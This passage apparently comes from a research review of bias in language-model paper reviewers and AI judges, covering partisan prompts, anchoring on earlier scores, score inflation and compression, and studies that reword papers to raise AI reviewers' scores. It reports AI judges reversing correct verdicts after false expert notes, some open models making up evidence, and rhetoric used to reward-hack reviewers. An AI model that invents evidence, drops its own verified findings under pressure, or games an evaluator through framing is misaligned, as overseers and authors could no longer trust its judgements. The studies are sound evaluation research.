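Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2025), in *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, used 1,490 real research articles from eight pairs of rival schools of sociology, such as positivism, which looks for measurable regularities in society, and postmodernism, which denies that any neutral standpoint exists. GPT-4o mini scored each article's title and abstract from 1 to 4, using the guidelines of the UK's national research assessment. It scored each article five times under each of five prompts. One prompt was neutral. The other four told the model to follow either the article's own school or the rival one, with or without opposing the other side.

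This experiment varied the reviewer's school and kept the article the same, whereas Mahoney had varied the finding for referees of one school. Articles scored highest when the model followed the article's school, though only slightly higher than with the neutral prompt. They scored lowest when the model followed the rival school and opposed the article's, and this held for 14 of the 16 sets of articles.

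A second study used 3,940 articles and better searches, after a check found that only 66% of a sample from the first study belonged to the intended school. Its prompts described beliefs instead of naming schools, and asked the model to "attach less value" to the rival belief rather than oppose it. The prompt with this instruction still produced the lowest average score in seven of ten sets. Scores fell most for articles that treat society as something to interpret, when the prompt told the model to believe in objective measurement.

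Telling the model to value a belief less is close to telling it to lower the score, so the experiment mainly shows that GPT-4o mini can act as a partisan reviewer. As Thelwall and colleagues point out, it does not show that the model was already biased. Under the neutral prompt, most rival schools in the first study received similar scores. A school of sociology is also partly a view about methods, so a follower may object to how a study was done, whatever it found.

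### What models say they value

The written reports in the sociology experiment never seemed to give an article's school as the reason for a low score, so an editor could not have spotted the partisan instruction by reading them. Models' general statements about their standards may be no more revealing.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, compared such statements with human scores, using 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences. They first asked o3-mini what makes one paper look stronger than another, without showing it any papers. They then showed it pairs in which human referees had scored one paper much higher and asked for possible explanations, repeating this with the unexplained pairs until 20 explanations covered 97% of the pairs. They used GPT-4o to check how often the same ideas came up in the model's first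 answers and in the referees' comments.

| | Model's answers without papers | Model's explanations of real scores | Referees' comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five explanations that gained most, such as storytelling | 15% | 61% | 21% |
| Five explanations that lost most, such as rigour | 68% | 17% | 50% |

When the model was given no papers, its answers were mostly about rigour. When it had to explain actual scores, its answers focused on the quality of a paper's narrative and its connections to other work. Human referees' comments were closer to the answers the model gave without papers. How often referees mentioned an idea correlated at 0.49 with how often it appeared in those answers, and at −0.14 with the share of real pairs the idea explained. The qualities that referees openly praised or criticised accounted for only about 6% of the variation in their scores.

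Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that referees reward storytelling without admitting it. The evidence is indirect, since a language model both proposed the explanations and decided which pairs they fitted, and "a better story" could fit almost any pair. The model also read summaries written by GPT-4o, although its judgements were highly consistent when it read full papers. More importantly here, the study explains human scores and did not measure what raises the scores a model reviewer gives. It still gives good reason not to rely on a model's description of its own standards to determine whether it prefers findings it agrees with.

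### Separating belief from a positive result

No published experiment appears to have varied whether a paper's finding agrees with what a model reviewer already believes while keeping the paper's method fixed. Koehler did this with human parapsychologists and sceptics, and a version for models would be easier to run. The experimenter would first ask the model, in separate sessions, how likely various effects are. They would then write a positive and a null version of each paper, covering some topics where the model rated an effect likely and others where it rated one unlikely.

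Let Δ₁ be the average score of the positive version minus that of the null version on topics where the model expects an effect, and Δ₀ the same difference where it expects none. If both preferences are equally strong on the two kinds of topic, then

positive-result preference = (Δ₁ + Δ₀) / 2

agreement preference = (Δ₁ − Δ₀) / 2

Suppose the positive version scores 1.0 point higher where the model expects an effect and 0.4 points lower where it doesn't. The positive-result preference is then 0.3 points and the agreement preference 0.7. Researchers who tested only topics where the model expects an effect would find a 1.0-point difference and might attribute all of it to the positive-result preference.

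Topics where a model expects an effect may differ in other ways from topics where it doesn't. Researchers could avoid this problem by training copies of one model to hold opposite beliefs about an invented drug, much as Zahraei and colleagues did with Anvik, and having both copies review the same papers.

### A verdict suggested beforehand

A model reviewer may also learn what someone else thought of a paper before reading it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied this using model judges that grade the work of AI agents and can check it by running code, querying databases and opening files. In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the run 0.99. When the prompt included a false note that an expert had already found the run a failure, the judge again confirmed the 200 rows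 but failed the run with a score of 0.70.

The experiment covered four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B) and five sets of tasks whose correct verdicts the team could establish independently. Each judge assessed a run three times without a note and three times with a note that contradicted its majority verdict. The false notes overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct, and every judge reversed some verdicts on every set of tasks. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about 10%.

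The Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they had investigated longer. According to a panel of three models that compared the runs with and without notes, Opus reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note in 75% of its harmful reversals, and Sonnet did so in 67%. Opus was on that panel, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The two open models more often stopped checking early or made up evidence.

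Some deference is reasonable, since the judges could not tell that the experimenters had invented the expert. The note always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so it was true whenever that verdict was wrong. Sonnet reversed its verdict after 30% of the true notes and 18% of the false ones. At those rates, contradicting a judge on every item lowers its accuracy if it was initially right more than 62.5% of the time. Instructing Sonnet not to defer to earlier verdicts cut reversals after false notes to 5%, but it also cut reversals after true notes to 12%.

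Brown and colleagues also tested different wordings of the note with Sonnet. Stating that a particular error was present had much more influence than asking Sonnet to check for it, and a note from a domain expert had more influence than one from an earlier AI judge. On four of the five sets of tasks, a false report of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false report of success. If paper review works the same way, a hostile comment would hurt a good paper more than praise would help a bad one.

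None of the tasks involved reviewing a paper. Reversals were less common on software tasks with tests that the judge could run than on some tasks that are harder to verify, although the team did not measure how verifiable each set was. A model reviewer usually has less to check than these judges had, and may see neither the data nor the code, so there is some reason to expect more deference in paper review.

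### Earlier scores

Conferences and automated writing systems may also show reviewers a revised paper's previous score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision, gave an attempt number and reported an earlier score, which the experimenters had chosen at random from scores below 4.

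Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by an average of 0.71 points, and its pass rate dropped by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by an average of 0.41 points. The other six models' scores fell by between 0.01 and 0.27 points, and only Llama-3.1-8B's confidence interval included zero. The team attempted 192,000 evaluations but rightly based its intervals on the 20 texts. The effect was smallest for code reviews, at 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers.

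It is less clear that the value of the earlier score pulled the new scores down. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt only called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it included an earlier score. An earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9, so the model may have been responding mainly to the fact that the text had failed before. On one summary, though, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27. Every earlier score was a failing one, so the experiment didn't test whether a high one would have raised the new score.

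A test on real business data found a similar effect with category labels. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 marketing messages that an older model had misclassified, and it corrected 21.6% of them when it did not see the old label and 11.3% when it did. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving such history out of the prompt when it is irrelevant. A resubmitted paper's old score is easy to leave out, but the earlier criticisms are harder to omit because a reviewer needs them to judge whether the authors have dealt with them. The experiment did not test whether written criticism has the same effect as a number.

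## Is a generous reviewer the same as a biased one?

Many language models give papers much higher scores than human referees do, especially weak papers. This generosity and a preference for positive results are separate faults, and a model can have either one alone. But they can interact, because when a reviewer gives nearly every paper the same score, even a slight preference for positive results can decide which paper ranks first.

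### The parts of a score

A simple formula keeps the faults apart:

score = a + b × quality + c × positive result + noise

Here a is the reviewer's general scoring level, and b is how much the score rises when a paper is one point better. "Positive result" is 1 for a paper that has one and 0 for a null paper, so c is the preference for positive results, measured as the bonus they receive. Noise is whatever changes from one reading to the next. Score inflation usually means a high a, and score compression means a low b.

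Raising *a* adds the same amount to every paper, so it leaves the ranking unchanged. A conference that accepts the top 30% of papers would choose the same ones. The extra points matter if the conference accepts everything above a fixed score, or if only some papers get the generous reviewer.

Lowering b can change the ranking. A null paper of quality q₀ scores a + b × q₀, and a positive paper of quality q₁ scores a + b × q₁ + c. Leaving noise aside, they draw level when

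q₀ − q₁ = c / b

so c/b is the extra quality that a null paper needs. If b halves and c stays the same, the null paper needs twice as much.

### The August 2026 scoring audit

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, score 165 submissions to ICLR 2026 from 1 to 10. Human referees' scores had averaged 3.4 for the clear rejects, 5.4 for the borderline papers and 6.8 for the clear accepts. When the models read the text without the figures, their average scores for every group were between 7.0 and 7.2.

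If we take the average human score as the measure of quality, b is 1 for human referees. From clear rejects to clear accepts, quality rises by 3.4 points and the models' scores rise by at most 0.2, so their b is at most 0.059. The table compares a null paper from the clear accepts with a positive paper from the borderline group, using a hypothetical c of 0.1 points in every row.

| Reviewer | Null paper, quality 6.8 | Positive paper, quality 5.4 | c/b |
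|---|---|---|---|
| Human level (a = 0, b = 1) | 6.8 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| Generous (a = 2, b = 1) | 8.8 | 7.5 | 0.1 |
| Compressed (a = 6.8, b = 0.059) | 7.20 | 7.22 | 1.7 |

A tenth of a point doesn't change the order in the first two rows, but it puts the weaker paper first in the third. If c were 0.2, also hypothetical, a positive paper from the clear rejects would tie with a null paper from the clear accepts.

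The true b is probably a little higher than 0.059. Alharbi sorted the papers partly by their human scores, so some of the clear accepts were papers that happened to get generous referees, and the real difference in quality between the groups is smaller than 3.4 points.

The reason the scores are compressed also matters. If a model's judgments of papers range widely but it squeezes all its scores into a narrow band, b and c shrink together and c/b stays the same. The ratio grows only if the model has trouble telling good work from bad but still responds to whether the result is positive. This is plausible because the result usually appears in the abstract, while flaws in the method take work to find, but the audit did not test it.

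Alharbi tested a different preference, for prestigious authors, by giving the models the same papers with different affiliations. Qwen's scores averaged 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure invented ones, and Pixtral's averaged 7.13 and 7.08. Alharbi concludes that affiliation had no effect, so these very generous models apparently lack a preference that earlier studies found in human referees. But differences of 0.05 or 0.06 points may not be negligible, since clear rejects and clear accepts can be only 0.2 points apart.

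### Weak papers gain the most

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini score 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, another large machine-learning conference. The model's average score was 6.86, compared with 5.70 for human referees. At ICLR, it scored papers with a human average of 3.5 about 2.5 points higher than the referees did, but scored papers with a human average of 7.5 about 0.3 points lower. Its scores therefore rose by only about 1.2 points while human scores rose by four, which implies a b of about 0.3.

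Zhu and colleagues used a fixed cutoff of 5.0 because at least 95% of the accepted poster papers had a higher average score from human reviewers. GPT-5-mini scored 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers at or above 5.0, so the cutoff would have kept out almost none of them.

*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) tested nine open models, including Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120b, on full papers. The models' average scores ranged from 7.56 to 8.98 out of 10. Their scores differed from the human score by about 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that humans had rated 3 or lower, but by only 0.55 to 1.02 points on papers rated 7 or higher. A reviewer that gave every paper an 8 without reading it would do about as well on the highly rated papers, where Akella and colleagues call the models' accuracy reasonable.

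Averages close to 9 would also make c hard to measure. A model that gives a null paper 9 out of 10 can add at most one point for a positive result, so a matched pair might show little difference even if the model had a strong preference.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash with human referees on 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions. On papers that the referees had rated about 4 or lower, the four models scored 2.4 to 3.2 points higher. On middling papers they scored 1.2 to 1.7 points higher, and on the best papers some models scored above the referees and others below.

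Part of this pattern would appear with any new reviewer. Some papers have a low human average because they are weak, and others because they were assigned harsh reviewers. A second group of human reviewers would also score the unlucky papers higher, and so would seem to overrate weak work.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) largely avoided this problem by using one randomly chosen human review to sort the papers and the remaining reviews to compare scores. It covered more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. Human referees submitted the reviews, but some contained wording typical of language models. On the weakest ICLR papers, these model-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the others did, and the difference disappeared on better papers.

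That compression is mild compared with what Sharma and colleagues found when GPT-4o, working alone, reviewed several hundred papers from 2025. It gave almost all of them between 6 and 7, whatever their quality. The referees who used a model in practice evidently did not just copy scores like these.

### Generous models that still rank papers

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) had three models review 50 ICLR 2026 papers in the versions that the human referees had seen. The conference had accepted 21 and rejected 29. The last two columns below set the human gap between accepted and rejected papers as b = 1 and again use a hypothetical c of 0.1.

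| Reviewer | Average score | Accepted minus rejected | Implied b | c/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human referees | 4.3 | 1.53 | 1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 7.9 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | −0.03 | about 0 | no limit |

GPT-5 was 2.5 points more generous than the referees, but its scores correlated with theirs at 0.62. The correlations were 0.13 for Qwen3 and −0.01 for Llama 4. If GPT-5 had a slight preference for positive results, a null paper would need to be only slightly better to overcome it. The same preference in Llama 4 could outweigh any difference in quality. These estimates are rough because they come from only 50 papers, and Qwen3's true gap could plausibly be as large as 0.4 points.

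A c of 0.1 is also a modest assumption. Individual human scores in this sample had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so a penalty of 37.3% of a standard deviation, like the economists', would be about 0.7 points.

A model's scores can rise or fall overall without much change in how it ranks papers. When Qin and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 stricter instructions, the gap between its average score and the higher-scoring model's human benchmark fell from 1.46 points to 0.20. Its rank correlation with the human scores, which measures agreement on the order of the papers, rose only from 0.377 to 0.387.

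AI-written reviews at a real conference also contain some information about quality. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with at least one human review and at least one that a detector classified as AI-generated. The human scores would rank a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 82% of the time, and the AI scores would do so 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures probably overstate somewhat how well the scores track quality, since the official reviews help to determine which papers are accepted.

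The detector classified 21% of all reviews at the conference as AI-generated. A high value of a is no longer harmless when only some papers get an AI reviewer, because those papers gain points that their competitors don't.

Some automated systems rank papers better than the single models above. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) describes one that reviews each paper and then audits its own review. The paper reports that the system's scores had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.67 on 41 ICLR 2026 papers about foundation models, and 0.52 on 25 papers about generative models. Severe compression is therefore avoidable, although these groups are small.

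### Models at or below the human level

Language models aren't always more generous than human referees, either. Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, used 400 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2024 and told the models to be as selective as the conference. On the ICLR papers, human referees gave an average score of 5.70, compared with 5.53 from GPT-4o mini, 4.50 from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 4.38 from Gemini 1.5 Flash. On the NeurIPS papers, both Gemini models again gave lower scores than the referees, and GPT-4o mini gave about the same.

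These stricter models still had trouble separating good papers from bad. In 15 of 24 tests, Bonifazi and colleagues found no significant difference between a model's scores for accepted and rejected papers, whereas human reviewers' scores for the two groups differed significantly every time. Each test compared only 25 accepted papers with 25 rejected ones, so some real differences probably went undetected. But the results suggest that a model's scores can be compressed without being inflated.

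*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on 898 papers from ICLR 2023, ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2022. Llama-3.3-70B rated papers 1.50 to 2.43 points higher than the human referees did, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 rated them 0.45 and 0.54 points lower than the referees did at the two ICLR conferences, and GPT-5.4-mini rated them lower at all three conferences.

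Such averages depend on which papers are sampled. Li and colleagues sampled equally from four ICLR 2025 outcomes, three of which were kinds of acceptance, so strong papers were heavily overrepresented. A model that overrates weak papers and underrates strong ones will look harsher on this sample than on a typical set of submissions.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) reported results separately for 100 rejected ICLR 2026 papers, 100 accepted as posters and 100 selected for talks, with the groups matched by topic. The table shows the median scores.

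| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human referees | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the talks lower than the referees did, but did not differ significantly from them on rejected papers or posters. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored all three groups higher than the referees did. All three models separated accepted from rejected papers, but none distinguished the talks from the posters. A single b is therefore too simple for these models, because their scores vary with quality near the acceptance line but hardly at all above it. A preference for positive results could influence which accepted papers get a talk more than it influences which papers are accepted.

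Scores at ICLR 2026 went up in steps of two, so a c of 0.1 would raise about one paper in twenty by a whole step, rather than every paper by a tenth of a point. One step can change a decision because many papers are close to the cutoff. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimates that about 30% of ICLR 2026 decisions would flip if one randomly chosen referee moved a score by one step.

Acceptance rates can also look right even when the individual decisions are poor. Verma and Landrum (2026), in *All Accept, No Reject*, had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from PeerRead, a public collection of papers and reviews. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini accepted more than 98% of them. The acceptance rates of o3 and GPT-5 were close to the human rate of about 67%, but all six models matched the human decisions very poorly.

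A reviewer that approved a random 67% of these papers, the same share that humans accepted, would agree with the human decisions about 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). One that approved everything would agree 67% of the time. Matching the human acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that a model picks the right papers.

The same model can be generous in one role and harsh in another. Sharma and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the human reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and asked it to make the final decision, as a senior referee would. It accepted 19.1%, while the conference accepted 46.5%.

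### What score levels can reveal about c

Average scores mix all three parts of the formula. If p is the share of papers with positive results, the gap between a model's average and the human average is

(difference in a) + (difference in b) × average quality + (difference in c) × p

Suppose 95% of the papers have positive results. A model that scores every paper 0.95 points higher than human referees do will have the same average score as a model that adds one point to the referees' scores for positive papers only. In a field where nearly every paper reports an improvement, it would therefore be hard to tell a strong preference for positive results from general generosity by looking at average scores.

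Agreement with human scores is no better as evidence, because only the difference in c enters the formula. Human referees themselves prefer positive results, and a model with exactly the same preference would show no gap. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 may match the referees on rejected papers partly because they share this preference. A model that scores papers lower than the referees do could also have it.

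Compression can also look like a preference. In the ICLR data, model assistance appeared to raise review scores by 0.63 points for papers containing model-written text and by 0.25 for other papers. But the papers with model-written text were weaker on average, and assisted reviews were more generous to weak papers in general. When Sharma and colleagues compared assisted and unassisted reviews of the same papers, this gap shrank from 0.38 points to 0.10 and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero.

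A reviewer could wrongly seem to favor null results for the same reason. If the null papers in a sample were one point weaker on average, a reviewer with GPT-5's b of 0.57 would seem to score them 0.43 points more generously than human referees do, even if the result had no effect on its scores.

Averaging several model reviews reduces noise but does not remove any preference that the models share. In a test on 60 ICLR 2026 papers, Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and at 0.15 with human scores. The models evidently respond to some of the same features of a paper, which may or may not include positive results.

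Inflation limits how much a preference can affect some decisions. A model that approves more than 98% of 137 manuscripts rejects at most two, so it can't be rejecting many papers with null results. But if an editor used the same model's scores to pick the ten best papers, or a training process used them as a reward, the differences between papers' scores would matter, and so would c.

Matched pairs can measure c directly. But the experimenter should also have the model score papers that differ clearly in quality, because a 0.1-point difference could be trivial for one model and decisive for another.

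## How much does the wording of the same result change the score?

When researchers gave model reviewers matched versions of the same full paper, the reviewers scored the assertively worded version about half a point higher on a ten-point scale than the cautiously worded one. Cautious wording usually lowers the score more than assertive wording raises it.

### Six features of rhetoric

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human scores. Each rewrite shifted one feature of the paper's rhetoric in one direction. For example, an agent might describe the paper's novelty more assertively or more cautiously, give favourable comparisons more or less emphasis, or present the findings as broadly applicable or as tied to the settings tested. Two models (GPT-5.5 and Claude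 Opus 4.8) each rewrote every paper for six features in both directions, producing 24 new versions per paper and 2,880 in all.

Five models reviewed the originals and the rewrites without knowing how a paper had been changed: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Possible scores were 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. The table shows the average change in score from the original across both rewriters, all five reviewers and two review prompts.

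| Feature | Stronger version | Weaker version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

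The three features that affect how good the science sounds changed the scores, but more sophisticated prose made almost no difference. For evidence and novelty, the gaps were also larger in the soundness and contribution scores than in the presentation score, which is the one that wording should affect.

A paper was 13 percentage points more likely to get an accepting score (6 or higher) with the stronger evidence framing than with the weaker one. The difference was 12 points for novelty and 9 for breadth. For each of the three, the stronger framing did better on more than 100 of the 120 papers.

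For a rough comparison, GPT-5's average scores for accepted and rejected papers from the same conference differed by 0.87 points in Fichtl and colleagues' sample. The gap for evidence framing is about two-thirds as large.

Papers that human referees had rated highly were no more resistant to rewording than those they had rated poorly. The model's first score mattered more. Under the ordinary prompt, stronger evidence framing raised the scores of papers the model had first scored 3 or lower by 1.05 points on average, while those it had scored 8 or higher lost 0.19. Much of this difference may arise because the first review happened to be harsh or generous. An author who rewrote only rejected papers could easily mistake this chance effect for the benefit of better rhetoric. Comparing the stronger and weaker versions avoids the problem, since both start from the same original.

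### Combining the rewrites

The gains from strengthening each feature are not additive. When Opus 4.8 strengthened all six features at once, scores under the ordinary prompt rose by 0.29 points. Its six separate rewrites had raised scores by 1.14 points in total, and strengthening the evidence framing alone had raised them by 0.32. GPT-5.5's combined rewrites raised scores by only 0.02 points.

Rewriting Opus's version a second time raised its gain to 0.41 points, and a third round added little. Li and colleagues also gave each rewriter a review of its first attempt, but on average this did no better than asking for a second rewrite without one. Wording alone seems to raise scores by only a limited amount, at least when the rewriter isn't searching for what a particular reviewer likes.

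### Differences between reviewers

The next table shows how each reviewer responded when Opus 4.8 changed the claims about novelty, again under the ordinary prompt.

| Reviewer | Original | More assertive | More cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.72 | 7.82 | 7.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 6.88 | 7.14 | 6.41 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.29 | 6.67 | 5.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.38 | 5.48 | 5.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.20 | 5.14 | 4.71 |

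All five reviewers scored the assertive version higher than the cautious one, but the gap was about three times as large for GPT-5 mini as for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 5 scored even the assertive version slightly lower than the original. Across all twelve kinds of rewrite, its scores fell by about 0.2 points on average, while the other reviewers' averages stayed close to the original scores or rose slightly. Testing only assertive rewrites might have made Sonnet 5 appear unaffected by rhetoric, although it clearly gave lower scores for cautious wording.

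The second prompt was much stricter. It told the reviewer to start from a score of 3, to go higher only for concrete evidence, and not to reward confident framing without technical support. The average score of the rewritten papers fell by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93, but the papers stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.86. In the earlier formula, the prompt mainly lowered *a*, the reviewer's general scoring level.

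The strict prompt did not make the reviewers less sensitive to wording. On average, the gap for evidence framing grew from 0.46 to 0.72 points and the gap for novelty from 0.47 to 0.61, while the gap for breadth hardly changed. The pattern varied by reviewer, and Li and colleagues conclude that strictness had no consistent effect on sensitivity. The scale may partly explain the wider average gaps. Under the ordinary prompt, many papers scored 8 and could rise only to 10, which was rare. The strict prompt moved more papers to the middle of the scale, where scores had room to rise or fall.

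### Did the science stay the same?

These figures measure sensitivity to framing only if the rewriters did not change the science. For this, the experiment relied largely on instructing them to preserve the methods, reported values, comparisons and findings. A program then checked items such as citations, labels, equations, code and the bibliography, but not the meaning of the prose. The rewriters could also change captions, tables and the presentation of some numbers. If a rewriter playing down the evidence dropped an informative comparison, a reviewer would have had good reason to lower the score.

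Even a faithful rewrite can change more than style. A paper that limits its findings to the settings it tested claims less than one that stresses their general use, so a reviewer may reasonably see a smaller contribution. Narrower framing did lower the contribution score more than the others. The instructions for the combined rewrite also asked the agent to state which method was compared with which baseline, and on what data. That can make a paper easier to assess, and a reviewer may reasonably give it some credit for that.

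The difference between the two rewriters adds to the doubt. Across both prompts, the gap for evidence framing averaged 0.77 points for Opus 4.8's versions and 0.41 for GPT-5.5's. Opus may have pushed the rhetoric further or strayed further from the original content, and the scores don't show which. The gap for vocabulary was tiny, so the act of rewriting probably doesn't drive the results. But rewriting the evidence or the claims may still have changed the content in a way that rewriting the vocabulary did not.

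In most conditions, Li and colleagues also collected only one review per version from each reviewer and prompt. This makes the score change for any single paper mostly uninformative, but it matters little for the averages across 120 papers. For example, the 95% confidence interval for weaker evidence framing under the ordinary prompt runs from −0.34 to −0.18 points.

### Hedges and boosters

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, stayed much closer to the original text. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half accepted and half rejected. The confident versions had more boosters (words such as "clearly" and "demonstrates"), and the cautious ones had more hedges (such as "may" and "suggests").

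In the confident versions, 80% of sentences were identical to the original, compared with 72% in the cautious versions. On an automatic test of factual consistency, scored from 0 to 1, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the cautious ones 0.895. The cautious versions' score rose to 0.935 when the team removed hedges and boosters before comparing the texts. The cautious versions may therefore have drifted slightly further from the original meaning.

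Six models reviewed the papers. The first two columns show how often each version scored higher, and the rest were ties. The other columns show average scores.

| Reviewer | Confident higher | Cautious higher | Original | Confident | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
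| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

Every model preferred the confident versions, Sonnet 4.6 most consistently. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted only the confident version for 21.0% of the papers and only the cautious version for 2.8%. Gemma and Qwen also clearly preferred the confident versions, but they scored nearly everything so far above the threshold that the wording almost never changed a decision.

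Sonnet 4.6 also agreed with human referees better than GPT-5.5 or Gemini did. Its scores were closer to the average of a paper's human referees than another human referee's score was. Evidently, a model can agree closely with human scores and still be sensitive to framing.

All six reviewers scored the cautious versions lower than the original papers, by between 0.07 points (GPT-5.5) and 0.94 points (GLM 4.7). Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, by at most 0.12 points, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini scored them significantly lower. One reason for the difference between the effects of caution and confidence is that the cautious versions were much further from normal writing, with 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. Machine-learning papers contain few hedges, so there were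 few to remove in the confident versions.

*Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* separated style from substance in 8,485 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 by having models write up the same content in several styles and comparing the results. It found that rhetorical strength rose sharply after 2023, largely because authors were using language models to help them write. A cautious author may therefore stand out more than before.

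Both rewritten versions also lost every mention of an appendix, as the rewriting instructions required. A paper that mentions further experiments in an appendix may look more thorough, even to a reviewer that can't see the appendix. This might partly explain why Gemini scored both the confident and cautious versions at least half a point below the original. It doesn't affect the comparison between those two versions, since the same mentions were removed from both.

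### Adding the words one at a time

Macharla Vasu and colleagues then changed hedges and boosters separately, using word lists and simple rules that left the surrounding text unchanged, and tested the edits on three of the reviewers. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores with all three. Sonnet 4.6, for instance, scored the hedged text lower for 39% of the papers and higher for 6%. Removing boosters made a significant difference only with Sonnet 4.6.

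Some of the apparent penalty for hedging may be a penalty for awkward editing. A third edit added boosters to the cautious versions, which should have raised scores if the models simply liked confident words, but it lowered them with all three reviewers. GPT-5.5 scored the text with added boosters lower for 21% of papers and higher for 7%, almost the same as the 23% and 7% for added hedges. A text full of both "may" and "clearly" reads inconsistently, and inserting words by rule can make any sentence clumsy. Sonnet 4.6 reacted much more strongly to added hedges than to added boosters, so hedging itself probably matters for that model.

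In another comparison, the reviewers largely separated writing style from scientific quality. The team rewrote the papers with features typical of native or non-native English, without introducing mistakes. No reviewer's overall scores differed significantly between the two versions. Four of the six rated the native-style versions as clearer, but their scores for soundness, significance and evidence were largely unaffected. But confident wording raised those three scores with all six reviewers, so the models seem to take confidence as a sign of stronger science.

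These two experiments show that the models are sensitive to wording, but not that the models are more sensitive than people, because neither experiment gave the same pairs of papers to human referees. Human referees may be worse in some respects. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, which found preliminary evidence that academics rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native.

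### Numbers in abstracts

Removing precise numbers from an abstract also lowers its score, although this arguably changes the content as well as the wording. Al-Amodi, whose experiment with GPT-4o-mini is described earlier, edited 36 ICLR 2024 abstracts by hand. In one, a balanced accuracy of 86.6% became "high balanced accuracy", and an average improvement of 30.5% over standard prompts became "a performance lift".

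GPT-4o-mini's average scores for rejected, borderline and accepted papers were all between 82 and 84 on a scale from 1 to 100. The average loss of 1.97 points was therefore about as large as the whole difference between the groups.

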